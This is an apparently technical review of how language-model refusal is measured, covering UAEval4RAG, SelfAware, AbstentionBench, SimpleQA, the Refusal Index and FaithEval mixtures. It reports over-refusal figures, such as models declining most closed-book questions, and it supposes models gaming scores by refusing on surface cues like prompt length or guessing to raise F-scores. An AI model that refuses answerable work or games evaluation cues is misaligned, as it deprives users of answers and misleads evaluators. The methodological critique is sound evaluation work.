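Averaging the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, then combining the two averages, also removes the effect of their ratio. Peng, Choubey and colleagues do this in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) with UAEval4RAG, a tool that generates unanswerable requests for any collection of documents. They argue that general sets of unanswerable questions are too easy for a RAG system. If someone asks a Disney chatbot how to commit a financial crime, the system may refuse only because the retriever finds nothing relevant.

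UAEval4RAG covers six kinds of request:

- **Underspecified:** "Is a pet allowed?", with no mention of where.
- **False presupposition:** a question about the opening of a Disney resort in Georgia, where there is none.
- **Nonsensical:** "How do I turn purple into time?"
- **Modality-limited:** a request for a photo from a system that handles only text.
- **Safety-concerned:** a harmful request related to the documents.
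- **Out-of-database:** a relevant question that the documents don't answer.

For the first five kinds, a language model reads a randomly chosen passage, writes a request and explains why it fits the category. A second prompt then checks the result. For out-of-database questions, which most resemble FaithEval's unanswerable items, the tool extracts key phrases from the documents, searches recent news for them, and has a language model write questions and answers from the articles. It then retrieves related passages from the collection and keeps a question only if none of them answers it.

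Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two document collections and found that 92% fitted their category. Unusually, each out-of-database question comes with an answer from a news article. A researcher could use these answers to check forced answers, although Peng and colleagues don't.

An LLM judge decides whether each response to an unanswerable request is acceptable for the request's category. For an underspecified request, the system may refuse, ask for clarification or cover several possibilities. For a request in an unsupported format, it must say that it can't handle the format. Three judges each agreed with human labels on 81% to 84% of 150 responses. The joint score is 0.7 times the share of correct answers to answerable questions plus 0.3 times the share of acceptable responses to unanswerable ones.

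Peng and colleagues tested three prompts on 500 answerable questions from TriviaQA and 600 unanswerable requests. The second and third prompts had more restrictive instructions about when to refuse.

| Prompt | Correct answers (%) | Acceptable responses (%) | Joint score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 88.0 | 53.2 | 77.6 |
| Second | 88.4 | 84.3 | 87.2 |
| Third | 74.8 | 83.0 | 77.3 |

The second prompt is the best, since the system handled unanswerable requests better with it and gave no fewer correct answers. The default and third prompts have almost the same joint score, but the system complied with too many unanswerable requests with the default prompt and left a fifth of the answerable questions unanswered with the third.

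A weighted score doesn't depend on the number of questions in each group, but it does depend on the weights. On questions from MuSiQue, GPT-4o answered 37.4% of the answerable ones correctly and gave acceptable responses to 59.8% of the unanswerable ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures were 30.2% and 87.8%. With a weight of 0.7 on correct answers and 0.3 on acceptable responses, Claude leads by 47.5 to 44.1. GPT-4o would lead if the weight on correct answers were above about 0.8. Peng and colleagues recommend that users choose the weights for their own application. This is more open than letting the mix of available questions set them, but readers still need the two separate figures.

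The share of acceptable responses also averages over very different abilities. With documents from TriviaQA, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% of out-of-database questions but only 17% of underspecified ones. A developer who mainly worries about missing documents would learn more from the 81% than from the average of 52.5%.

### Telling the groups apart by style

Pooled answerable and unanswerable questions may also differ in topic, length or source, and a model can use these differences to decide when to refuse. It could then have high recall and a low false refusal rate without checking whether the text contains the answer, so reporting the two rates separately doesn't solve this problem.

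*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, a dataset of 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. The unanswerable ones came from websites such as Quora, where people often post questions to start a discussion. The answerable ones came from SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, which ask for short facts. The researchers used a program to choose the answerable questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones, which makes the topics more alike, but the two groups may still differ in style. A model that refuses any question that sounds like a discussion topic would do well on SelfAware, but this habit would not help it when a user asks about a clause that is missing from a contract.

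Prompt length can also reveal whether a question is answerable. AbstentionBench makes its modified mathematics and science problems unanswerable by removing the opening of the original, so the unanswerable version is always shorter. A program that refused short prompts might score well without using their content. The tested models evidently didn't rely on this cue much, since their recall was close to zero on MediQ, where the patient's details were missing. But a model trained on such problems could easily learn to use it.

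In two parts of UnknownBench, an invented word can reveal that a question is unanswerable. Refusing a question because it contains an unfamiliar name is sensible up to a point, but a model that did this would also refuse questions about real things with rare names. In UAEval4RAG, a language model writes the unanswerable requests, while the answerable questions come from existing datasets. The out-of-database questions are also based on recent news, so a model might recognise them by their dates.

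Training data can strengthen these cues. The Tülu models' training data includes part of CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not fulfil, and AbstentionBench includes other questions from the same dataset. The Tülu models may therefore refuse some of those questions because the questions resemble training examples.

AbstentionBench reduces the problem somewhat by scoring each dataset separately before averaging the scores. A model gains nothing from telling medical questions apart from moral dilemmas if both datasets contain answerable and unanswerable questions. It can still use cues within a dataset, such as shorter prompts.

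When answerability depends on a supplied text, researchers can test for such cues by training a simple classifier on the questions alone. If it predicts answerability better than chance, the wording of the questions contains cues that a language model could also exploit. Pairing each question with both a sound and a flawed context removes these cues, because both groups then contain the same questions.

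## How the Refusal Index is computed

Refusal recall and the false refusal rate need behaviour labels, and labelling closed-book questions separately for each model takes many responses. Pan and colleagues designed the Refusal Index to need fewer responses and no such labels. It is meant to show whether a model refuses the questions it would get wrong, regardless of how often it refuses.

A developer can make most models refuse more questions by telling them to be cautious, but this doesn't necessarily change how well the models choose which questions to refuse. Pan and colleagues argue that the usual scores for factual questions mix how often a model refuses with how well it chooses.

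### SimpleQA and its scores

Their main experiments use SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short closed-book questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe the set in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They had one person write each question and another answer it independently, and kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third person then answered 1,000 of them, and Wei and colleagues estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the set is faulty.

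An LLM judge grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. An answer that contradicts the answer key is incorrect, even if the model hedges. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the judge on two.

If *c* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and *r* is the share it refuses, the usual scores are:

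- **Correct answer rate:** *c*
- **Correct given attempted:** *c* / (1 − *r*), the share of attempted questions that the model gets right
- **F-score:** 2*c* / (2 − *r*), the harmonic mean of the other two

This F-score is not the refusal F1 of the previous section, since it counts correct answers instead of correct refusals.

Suppose a language model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and it tends to refuse the ones it would get wrong. Four prompts make it increasingly cautious without changing this tendency. The counts in the table come from the statistical model behind the Refusal Index, with the index held at about 0.57 whenever the language model refuses any questions.

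| Refused | Right | Wrong | Correct answer rate | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 45 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 75 | 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The correct answer rate falls because an extra refusal can remove a right answer but never add one. Correct given attempted rises because the model mostly drops questions it would have got wrong. A model could score 100% on this second measure by answering a single question it was sure of. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later set of factuality tests that uses similar measures, also notes that plain accuracy favours guessing and accuracy on attempted questions favours refusing.

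The F-score is a compromise between the two, but it still favours guessing. If a guess has probability *q* of being right, replacing a refusal with it adds 2*q* to the top of the fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom (counting in questions), so the F-score should rise whenever *q* is more than half its current value. This threshold is lower than the one given by Wei and colleagues, who show that a model can expect to raise its F-score by guessing whenever it has at least an even chance of being right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% of SimpleQA unanswered and had an F-score of 35%, so it would have gained by guessing on any refused question where it had more than about a 17.5% chance of being right.

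Wei and colleagues suggest a score without this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. With *p* = 9, a model has a positive score only if it gets more than 90% of its attempts right, which none of the models they tested did. The drawback is that someone has to choose *p*.

Pan and colleagues include a similar weighted score in their comparison, *c* − *p*(1 − *r*). They state that they set *p* to 0.2, but their published SimpleQA scores fit *p* = 1. GPT-4.1, for example, has *c* = 0.34 and *r* = 0.06, which gives 0.15 with *p* = 0.2 and −0.60 with *p* = 1. The published score is −0.60. With *p* = 1, the score is a weak baseline for the Refusal Index because it equals minus the share of wrong answers, so a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score.

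### The two passes

In the first pass, the model may answer or refuse each question. The prompt contains ten worked examples and an instruction about when to return "UNANSWERED". Pan and colleagues wrote four versions of this prompt to produce different refusal rates. The version that encourages refusal least has no examples of refusal. The most cautious version has six, and its instruction is to prefer refusing over "risking a wrong answer".

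A program finds the refusals by searching for the tag. GPT-4o-mini then grades the other responses against the answer key and picks out any refusals that don't use the tag.

In the second pass, the model receives only the questions it refused, with a prompt that tells it always to give an answer. The same judge grades these forced answers, and the researchers keep the first-pass grades for the other questions. They then know, for every question, whether the model refused it at first and whether its answer was wrong.

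For a model that refuses 30 of 100 questions, this method requires 130 responses, whereas estimating the model's refusal probabilities by repeated sampling could take thousands.

The two passes use different prompts, which could affect accuracy as well as refusals. To check, Pan and colleagues took the questions a model answered under each of two prompts and counted how often the answers were both right or both wrong. This agreement was above 90% between different first-pass prompts, and it was also high with the forced-answer prompt. The 90% figure is weaker evidence for models that get almost everything wrong, because a model that was right on a random 5% of questions under each prompt would still show about 90% agreement.

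### From four counts to a correlation

Pan and colleagues define the Refusal Index as Spearman's rank correlation between the probability that the model refuses a question and the probability that its answer would be wrong if it gave one. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the questions by each probability and correlates the ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Only the order matters, so a model can score well while refusing far too few questions, as long as the questions it is most likely to refuse are the ones it is most likely to get wrong.

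The two passes don't reveal these probabilities. They give only four counts:

| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused in the first pass** | *n*₁₁ | *n*₁₀ |
| **Answered in the first pass** | *n*₀₁ | *n*₀₀ |

To get a correlation from the counts, Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's inclination to refuse it and one for how hard it is for the model. Both scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is *ρ*. The model refuses when the first score is above a threshold, and its answer is wrong when the second score is above another threshold.

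The observed rates determine the thresholds. If a model refuses 16% of questions, its refusal threshold is about 1, because about 16% of a standard normal distribution lies above 1. The error rate over all questions, including the forced answers, determines the other threshold in the same way.

The remaining unknown is *ρ*. For any value of *ρ*, the normal model predicts what share of questions should fall in each of the four cells. If these shares are *p*₁₁, *p*₁₀, *p*₀₁ and *p*₀₀, the log-likelihood of the observed counts is

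*n*₁₁ log *p*₁₁ + *n*₁₀ log *p*₁₀ + *n*₀₁ log *p*₀₁ + *n*₀₀ log *p*₀₀.

A program finds the *ρ* that maximizes this sum, a method called maximum likelihood. Because the thresholds already match the refusal and error rates, this is the *ρ* at which the predicted share of questions that are both refused and wrong equals the observed share.

Statisticians call this *ρ* a tetrachoric correlation. The paper *CFA with binary variables in small samples* traces it to Pearson and describes it as the oldest measure of its kind. Psychologists, for example, may treat a right or wrong test answer as a sign of whether an underlying ability has passed a threshold.

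The last step converts *ρ* into a rank correlation with the standard formula for normal variables:

Refusal Index = (6/π) arcsin(*ρ*/2).

The calculation has an exact solution when the refusal and error rates are both 0.5. Both thresholds are then 0, and the share of questions above both is 1/4 + arcsin(*ρ*)/2π. Rearranging gives

*ρ* = sin(2π(*p*₁₁ − 0.25)).

For 100 questions, of which the model refuses 50 and would get 50 wrong, the results are:

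| Refused and wrong | Error rate on refused questions | Error rate on answered questions | *ρ* | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 70% | 30% | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 80% | 20% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

With 25, the model's refusals are no better than random, and with 50, it refuses exactly the questions it would get wrong. For other rates, the index has to be computed numerically. The earlier model refused 40 of 100 closed-book questions. It would have got 30 of those 40 wrong and 15 of the other 60 wrong, which gives an index of about 0.69.

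Pan and colleagues provide a short Python function for the calculation, but their description of its inputs is misleading. They describe the first input as the accuracy on attempted questions, whereas the function needs the correct answer rate over *all* questions, which it divides by the share attempted. In the second row of the table above, the right input is 0.35, and the function returns 0.57. With an input of 0.70, the accuracy on attempted questions, it would return almost exactly 1. The input for forced accuracy must also cover all questions, not just those in the second pass.

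The function returns 0 for a model that refuses nothing or everything. A rank correlation is undefined in both cases, so this 0 doesn't mean that the model refuses at random.

### What the estimate assumes

We cannot tell from four counts whether the hidden scores are normal. Pan and colleagues compared the normal model with three other ways of linking the scores (Student-*t*, Gumbel and Clayton copulas) and report that the normal model fitted best on average. But once the refusal and error rates are fixed, only the share of questions both refused and wrong remains to be fitted. The normal model can always match that share exactly, so no alternative can fit better, and any that can also match it fits equally well.

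The reported figures suggest a problem with the fitting. The Student-*t* model includes the normal one as a limiting case, so its best fit can't be worse, but its average log-likelihood is lower, at −1,859 compared with −1,832. The program probably didn't find the best fit for every model, so the comparison is not evidence that the normal assumption is right.

The assumption of normality matters a good deal. In the case with 35 refused and wrong questions, the normal model gives an index of 0.57. If the hidden scores could have any joint distribution, the same counts would fit any rank correlation from about −0.49 to 0.96. The extremes need very odd distributions, and the true value is probably much closer to 0.57, but the counts alone can't confirm that. Moss and Grønneberg (2023), in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data*, study the general problem of how far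 categories such as "refused" and "answered" can determine a correlation between hidden variables.

Another difficulty is that a model may refuse a question in one run and answer it in the next. The index is defined using probabilities but estimated from a single first-pass response to each question, so chance variation hides some of the relationship.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of refusing and a 60% chance of being wrong on each question in the harder half, and a 40% chance of each in the easier half. It is always more inclined to refuse the harder questions, so its index is 1 by definition. But if refusals and errors on each question are independent, the model will both refuse and get wrong only about 26 of 100 questions in a single run, and its estimated index will be about 0.06.

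Real models are probably more consistent than this, so the bias should be smaller. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026), a study of refusals in small models, accounts for the problem by collecting refusals over five random seeds. It treats a model's consistency with itself as the highest score any comparison between models could reach.

Pan and colleagues tested their estimate against repeated sampling. They asked each SimpleQA question 100 times and recorded how often the model answered instead of refusing. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right has a higher answering frequency than one it gets wrong. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across models, the Refusal Index had an 85% correlation with this measure, higher than that of any other score they compared.

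This is the best evidence that the index can be used to compare models, but it doesn't show that the values are accurate. If random variation lowered every model's index by a similar proportion, the correlation would stay high. There is some sign of this in the results for Qwen3-32B. Its index on SimpleQA was only 0.34, but in a separate test with mixed factual questions, its answering frequency had an AUROC above 0.91, close to the maximum of 1. Some of the gap could come from the different questions, since a mix of easy and hard ones makes a high AUROC easier to reach.

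The estimate also depends on the model obeying both prompts. If the model refuses again in the second pass, the researchers count the response as wrong, which can raise its index. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions at random and would get half of them right, so its index should be 0. If it refuses again on 10 of the 25 it could have answered correctly, the number of questions counted as both refused and wrong rises from 25 to 35, and the index rises to about 0.31. Pan and colleagues found that most models rarely refuse in the second pass. They advise using the index only with models that can follow both prompts, and only for refusals due to missing knowledge.

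### Stability across prompts and tests

If the index measures how well a model chooses its refusals, it should stay about the same when a prompt makes the model more cautious. Pan and colleagues tested this by running models on SimpleQA with each of the four first-pass prompts. For five of their 16 models, they report the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the four scores divided by their average). One of the five, "Qwen2-35B", isn't in their list of models and may be a misprint for Qwen3-235B.

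| Model | Correct given attempted | F-score | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| "Qwen2-35B" | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The index varied less than the F-score for every model, and less than half as much on average. For "Qwen2-35B", the correct-given-attempted score was more stable than the index. The index was least stable for Gemma-3-12B.

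The coefficient of variation exaggerates the difference for models that answer few questions correctly. Qwen3-32B has an F-score of about 0.05 and an index of 0.34, so a change of 0.01 is about 20% of its F-score but only about 3% of its index. The index still looks more stable overall, but five models are a small sample.

Pan and colleagues also checked whether each score ranks the models in the same order across eight settings: the four prompts on SimpleQA and four tests of hallucination. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. They give 0.25 as the value for random rankings.

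| Score | Unadjusted | Accuracy removed | Refusal rate removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Correct given attempted | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Refusal Index | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Without adjustment, the index gives much less consistent rankings than the F-score. Pan and colleagues attribute the F-score's consistency to accuracy, since a model that knows more than another on one test usually knows more on the next. When they removed the effects of both accuracy and refusal rate, the index gave the most consistent rankings, with an agreement of 0.49 compared with 0.39 for the F-score. When they removed only the effect of accuracy, the "correct given attempted" score was the most consistent, and when they removed only the effect of refusal rate, the F-score was more consistent than the index.

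The adjustment makes these figures hard to interpret. For each model separately, Pan and colleagues fitted a curve relating its score to its accuracy or refusal rate across the eight settings, then ranked the models by their residuals, the part of each score that the curve did not explain. These residuals average zero for every model. If one model's index were higher than another's by the same amount in every setting, the adjustment would remove that advantage, even though a stable ranking should reflect it. The unadjusted 0.47 is easier to interpret and suggests that the models' order on the index changes considerably from one setting to another.

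### Scores on SimpleQA

The 16 models date from 2024 and 2025 and include Qwen3-32B twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows seven of them, with 95% confidence intervals for the index in brackets.

| Model | Correct answer rate | Refusal rate | Correct given attempted | F-score | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
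| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.63) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.49 (0.45 to 0.53) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.33 (0.30 to 0.37) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.19) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |

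Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B are right on almost the same share of the questions they attempt, but Sonnet 4 attempts far fewer. Sonnet 4's higher index suggests that it is better at choosing which questions to refuse. A user who wants answers may still prefer Qwen3-235B, which answered 38% of all the questions correctly, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku is tied for the highest index but answered only about 2% correctly. The index doesn't measure how useful a model is, so it should appear beside the correct answer rate and the refusal rate.

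The result for Gemma-3-12B contains a reporting error, because the estimate of 0.25 lies outside its interval of −0.07 to 0.19. The other intervals in the table are centred close to their estimates, but this one is centred on 0.06. The published figures don't show whether the estimate or the interval is wrong. Gemma's refusals may be no better than random if the interval is right, but its score is close to GPT-4.1's if the estimate is right.

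The intervals are also too wide to settle many of the rankings. When Pan and colleagues drew random subsets of different sizes, the index needed about 25% more questions than the F-score or the correct-given-attempted score to reach a coefficient of variation of 0.1, because it depends on a weaker signal.

Pan and colleagues conclude that a model's family predicts its index better than its size or accuracy does. Accuracy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the index. Both Claude models and most of the Qwen models have a higher index than their accuracy would predict, and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models have a lower one. This pattern is tentative because each of these families has only two to four models.

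For the GPT models, the way OpenAI collected the questions may contribute. SimpleQA's question writers looked at four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept a question only if at least one response was incorrect, so they discarded questions that the models refused all four times. This favours questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly instead of refusing, and GPT-4.1 may share some of those mistakes.

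Errors in the answer key can also affect the index. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions after finding wrong answers, repetition and an uneven mix of topics. One step in that process checked 1,218 questions against several sources and removed 145 (12%), mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. This is well above OpenAI's estimate of 3%, but the samples differ because Haas and colleagues had deliberately kept questions that leading models got wrong. A faulty key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, so this selection favored questions with faulty keys.

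An error in the answer key lowers the index of a model that knows the true answer, because the model is unlikely to refuse the question and its correct answer is marked wrong. SimpleQA also has 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse most of the others. The confidence intervals come from resampling the questions as if they were independent, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

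Haas and colleagues also looked for responses that the judge graded differently on repeated attempts. One was to a question about how many years the character Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*. The reference answer is seven, but one model responded that the series gives no exact number. A judge could grade this as a refusal or as a false claim about the series, and that choice determines the question's cell in the two-by-two table. Pan and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by asking for refusals in a fixed format, but the judge still has to classify any response that doesn't use it.

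## Mixing FaithEval with PreciseWikiQA one to one

FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent items have no answer key, so Pan and colleagues mixed them one to one with PreciseWikiQA's closed-book questions, which do have one. This makes it possible to compute the Refusal Index, but a model's score then depends partly on how it handles questions that come without context.

### When every answer is wrong

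If a model refuses 40 of 100 unanswerable items and every answer counts as wrong, two of the four cells are empty:

| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused in the first pass** | 40 | 0 |
| **Answered in the first pass** | 60 | 0 |

In the normal model behind the index, the difficulty threshold for a wrong answer is then minus infinity, and every question exceeds it. The predicted share of questions that are both refused and wrong is then just the refusal rate, 0.4, and the predicted share answered and wrong is 0.6. Neither depends on the correlation *ρ*, so the log-likelihood is

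40 log 0.4 + 60 log 0.6 ≈ −67.3

for every *ρ* between −1 and 1. All values of *ρ* fit equally well, so the index is undefined.

The Python function in the paper returns 0 if the refusal rate is 0 or 1, but it has no such check for an error rate of 1. For the counts above, it would return a number that depends on how its search routine moves along a flat curve.

A few correct answers don't solve the problem, because two lucky guesses can move the index across its whole range. Suppose two of the 100 answers match a key by luck. If the model answered both of those questions in the first pass, every refused question has a wrong answer, and the index is 1. If it refused both, the index is −1. If it refused one and answered the other, the index is about −0.1.

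### The partner dataset

PreciseWikiQA is part of HalluLens, the hallucination benchmark by Bang and colleagues. Its questions ask for short facts, such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" They come from Wikipedia because most advanced models have probably seen it in training.

The questions are new each time someone runs the benchmark, so a model can't have memorised them. A program sorts 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked as good quality into ten groups by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely other pages are linked to a page. Bang and colleagues use centrality as a rough guide to how often a topic appears in training data. The program then draws 500 pages from each group and picks a random section of each.

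A language model then writes a question about the section and, in a separate step, answers it from the same section. If the section doesn't support an answer, the model writes another question. The program discards questions whose answers are longer than ten words. When Bang and colleagues checked a subset of the answers, 97.2% were correct. The scores varied little over three runs of the whole process, with an average standard deviation of about 1%.

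Pan and colleagues generated 2,000 questions this way instead of the usual 5,000. If 2.8% of the answer keys were wrong, about 56 questions would be affected, too few to change the results much.

HalluLens and the Refusal Index score refusals of PreciseWikiQA questions differently. HalluLens counts every refusal as a false refusal, because the model should have learned the fact. In the Refusal Index, a refusal raises the model's score if the answer it gives when forced to respond is wrong. Refusing a question about an obscure flautist may therefore lower a model's score in HalluLens but raise it on the Refusal Index.

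Models also differ in how often they refuse these questions. In HalluLens, Mistral Nemo refused 1.1% of them, GPT-4o 4.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 83.1%. These differences affect any score that includes PreciseWikiQA.

### The published scores

Pan and colleagues report the index for five models. PreciseWikiQA and FaithEval's counterfactual items both have answer keys, so each has its own column. The other two columns show the one-to-one mixtures.

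| Model | PreciseWikiQA | Unanswerable mixture | Inconsistent mixture | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

The average falls from 0.48 on PreciseWikiQA to 0.24 on the inconsistent mixture and 0.32 on the unanswerable one. Mistral-Large is an exception on the unanswerable mixture, scoring 0.52 compared with 0.50 on PreciseWikiQA, but that difference is too small to count as an improvement. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these scores, but Mistral-Large's interval on the larger SimpleQA set was about ±0.035.

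Pan and colleagues group PreciseWikiQA and the counterfactual items as "truth available" and the two mixtures as "truth unavailable". They conclude that models rely on partial information about the answer, from training or from the context, and are worse at deciding whether to refuse when the answer never appears in the context.

This explanation doesn't fit the inconsistent items. One of the two documents is the original text, which contains the true answer, but the model can't tell from the documents which answer is true. PreciseWikiQA questions have no context that could contain the answer, yet the average index is 0.48.

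The high counterfactual scores are also ambiguous, because Pan and colleagues don't specify which answer key they used. They take the scores as evidence that models are good at identifying and avoiding misleading texts. But FaithEval's key counts the answer supported by the false text as right, so a model that avoids the text gets the question wrong. If they used that key, a high index would mean that the model mostly refuses questions on which it would otherwise have *rejected* the text. If they used the true answer as the key, a high index would mean that the model mostly refuses questions on which the text would have misled it.

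### How the FaithEval half was graded

The paper also doesn't explain how the judge graded forced answers to FaithEval items in the mixtures. The judge's prompt requires a correct answer to compare with the response, and these items have none. Pan and colleagues write that their source code is in the supplementary materials, but the only code in the paper itself is the function that turns the final rates into an index after grading.

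The researchers could have graded the unanswerable items in at least three ways. They may have given the judge FaithEval's own ground truth, "unknown". They may have skipped the judge and counted every answer as wrong. Or they may have looked up the original answers in the source datasets, although they say the items "lack ground truth", which suggests they did not.

The first two possibilities give the same result. An ordinary answer such as "carpooling" is wrong because it doesn't match "unknown". Answering "unknown" in the second pass would also get no credit, because the judge is instructed to classify any response containing that word as not attempted, and the researchers count such responses as incorrect when the prompt forbids refusal. So it is reasonable to assume that every answer in the unanswerable half counts as wrong.

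The assumption is weaker for inconsistent items. If the key was "conflict", a model that reported the conflict would match it, so the judge would probably record a correct answer instead of a refusal.

### What the mixture measures

Pan and colleagues don't separate the contributions of the two halves, but we can with basic algebra. The following derivation is not from their paper, and it assumes that every answer in the FaithEval half counts as wrong.

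Let *rP* and *rF* be the refusal rates on the PreciseWikiQA and FaithEval halves, and let *eP* be the error rate on PreciseWikiQA, including forced answers. Let *b* be the share of PreciseWikiQA questions that are both refused and wrong. In the one-to-one mixture:

- The share of questions refused is (*rP* + *rF*) / 2.
- The share with a wrong answer is (*eP* + 1) / 2.
- The share both refused and wrong is (*b* + *rF*) / 2, because every refused FaithEval item also counts as wrong.

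The covariance of two yes-or-no variables is the share of cases where both are true minus the product of their separate shares. It is positive when refusals and errors occur together more often than chance would predict. For the mixture, it simplifies to

covariance = (*b* − *rP* × *eP*) / 2 + (*rF* − *rP*)(1 − *eP*) / 4.

The first term is half the covariance within PreciseWikiQA. The second depends on the difference in refusal rate between the two halves, and is positive if the model refuses more of the FaithEval items than of the PreciseWikiQA questions.

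The FaithEval half contributes only one number to the formula, the refusal recall *rF*, so the result doesn't depend on which of those items the model refuses. A benchmark made only of unanswerable items already provides that number without any forced answers.

Suppose a model refuses 40% of the PreciseWikiQA questions and would get 60% wrong, and 32% are in both groups. The covariance is 0.32 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.08. The next table also gives the phi coefficient, which is the plain correlation of two yes-or-no variables, and the Refusal Index calculated with the normal model. Only the refusal rate on the FaithEval half changes between the mixtures.

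| Test | Covariance | Phi | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA alone | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Mixture, *rF* = 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Mixture, *rF* = 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Mixture, *rF* = 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Mixture, *rF* = 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The model chooses its closed-book refusals equally well in every row. Its index stays at 0.51 in the mixture only if it refuses about 60% of the FaithEval items. If it refuses 40% of the items in each half, its index falls to 0.37.

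Some of that fall in the index reflects a fault in the model. It should refuse all the unanswerable items but only the 60% of closed-book questions it would get wrong, so it shouldn't refuse both at the same rate. But this fault is low recall, which is easier to understand when reported directly. The lower index doesn't show that the model became worse at telling which questions it would get wrong.

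Suppose instead that the model refuses 40% of PreciseWikiQA questions at random, so that its closed-book index is 0, and refuses 80% of the unanswerable items. Its index on the mixture is about 0.34, slightly above the five-model average of 0.32, and comes entirely from the difference between the halves.

### The effect of closed-book behaviour

A higher refusal rate on PreciseWikiQA reduces the second term of the formula even if the model's behavior on FaithEval doesn't change. For example, three models might each refuse 60% of the unanswerable items, get 60% of the closed-book questions wrong and have a closed-book index of 0.51. If they refuse 10%, 40% and 80% of the closed-book questions, their indices on the mixture are about 0.74, 0.51 and 0.10, respectively.

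The last model has the same refusal recall as the other two and is just more cautious when it is given no text. A researcher comparing the three scores might wrongly conclude that it copes badly with missing information. Such differences between models are quite likely, given the range of closed-book refusal rates in HalluLens.

The choice of partner dataset matters for the same reason. The factor (1 − *eP*) is the share of partner questions that the model would get right. If the partner questions are so hard that the model gets nearly all of them wrong, the two halves have almost the same error rate, and the model earns little credit for refusing more of the unanswerable items.

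The hypothetical partner datasets below show the effect on one model. The model refuses 60% of the unanswerable items and has an index of 0.51 on each partner alone.

| Partner questions | Refusal rate | Error rate | Index on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 20% | 0.77 |
| Medium | 40% | 60% | 0.51 |
| Hard | 70% | 90% | 0.37 |

If FaithEval were mixed with SimpleQA instead of PreciseWikiQA, the added questions would be very hard for some of the five models. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, refused 74% of SimpleQA questions and answered only 5% correctly. Questions about well-known facts would be easy. The choice of question set could double the index without changing how the model responds to an unanswerable context.

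### Working backwards from Llama-3.1-70B's score

Llama-3.1-70B is the only one of the five models with published PreciseWikiQA results from Bang and colleagues. It refused 52.0% of the questions and answered 30.1% correctly. These figures and its index of 0.52 from Pan and colleagues imply that it would get about 56% of the questions wrong if it answered them all.

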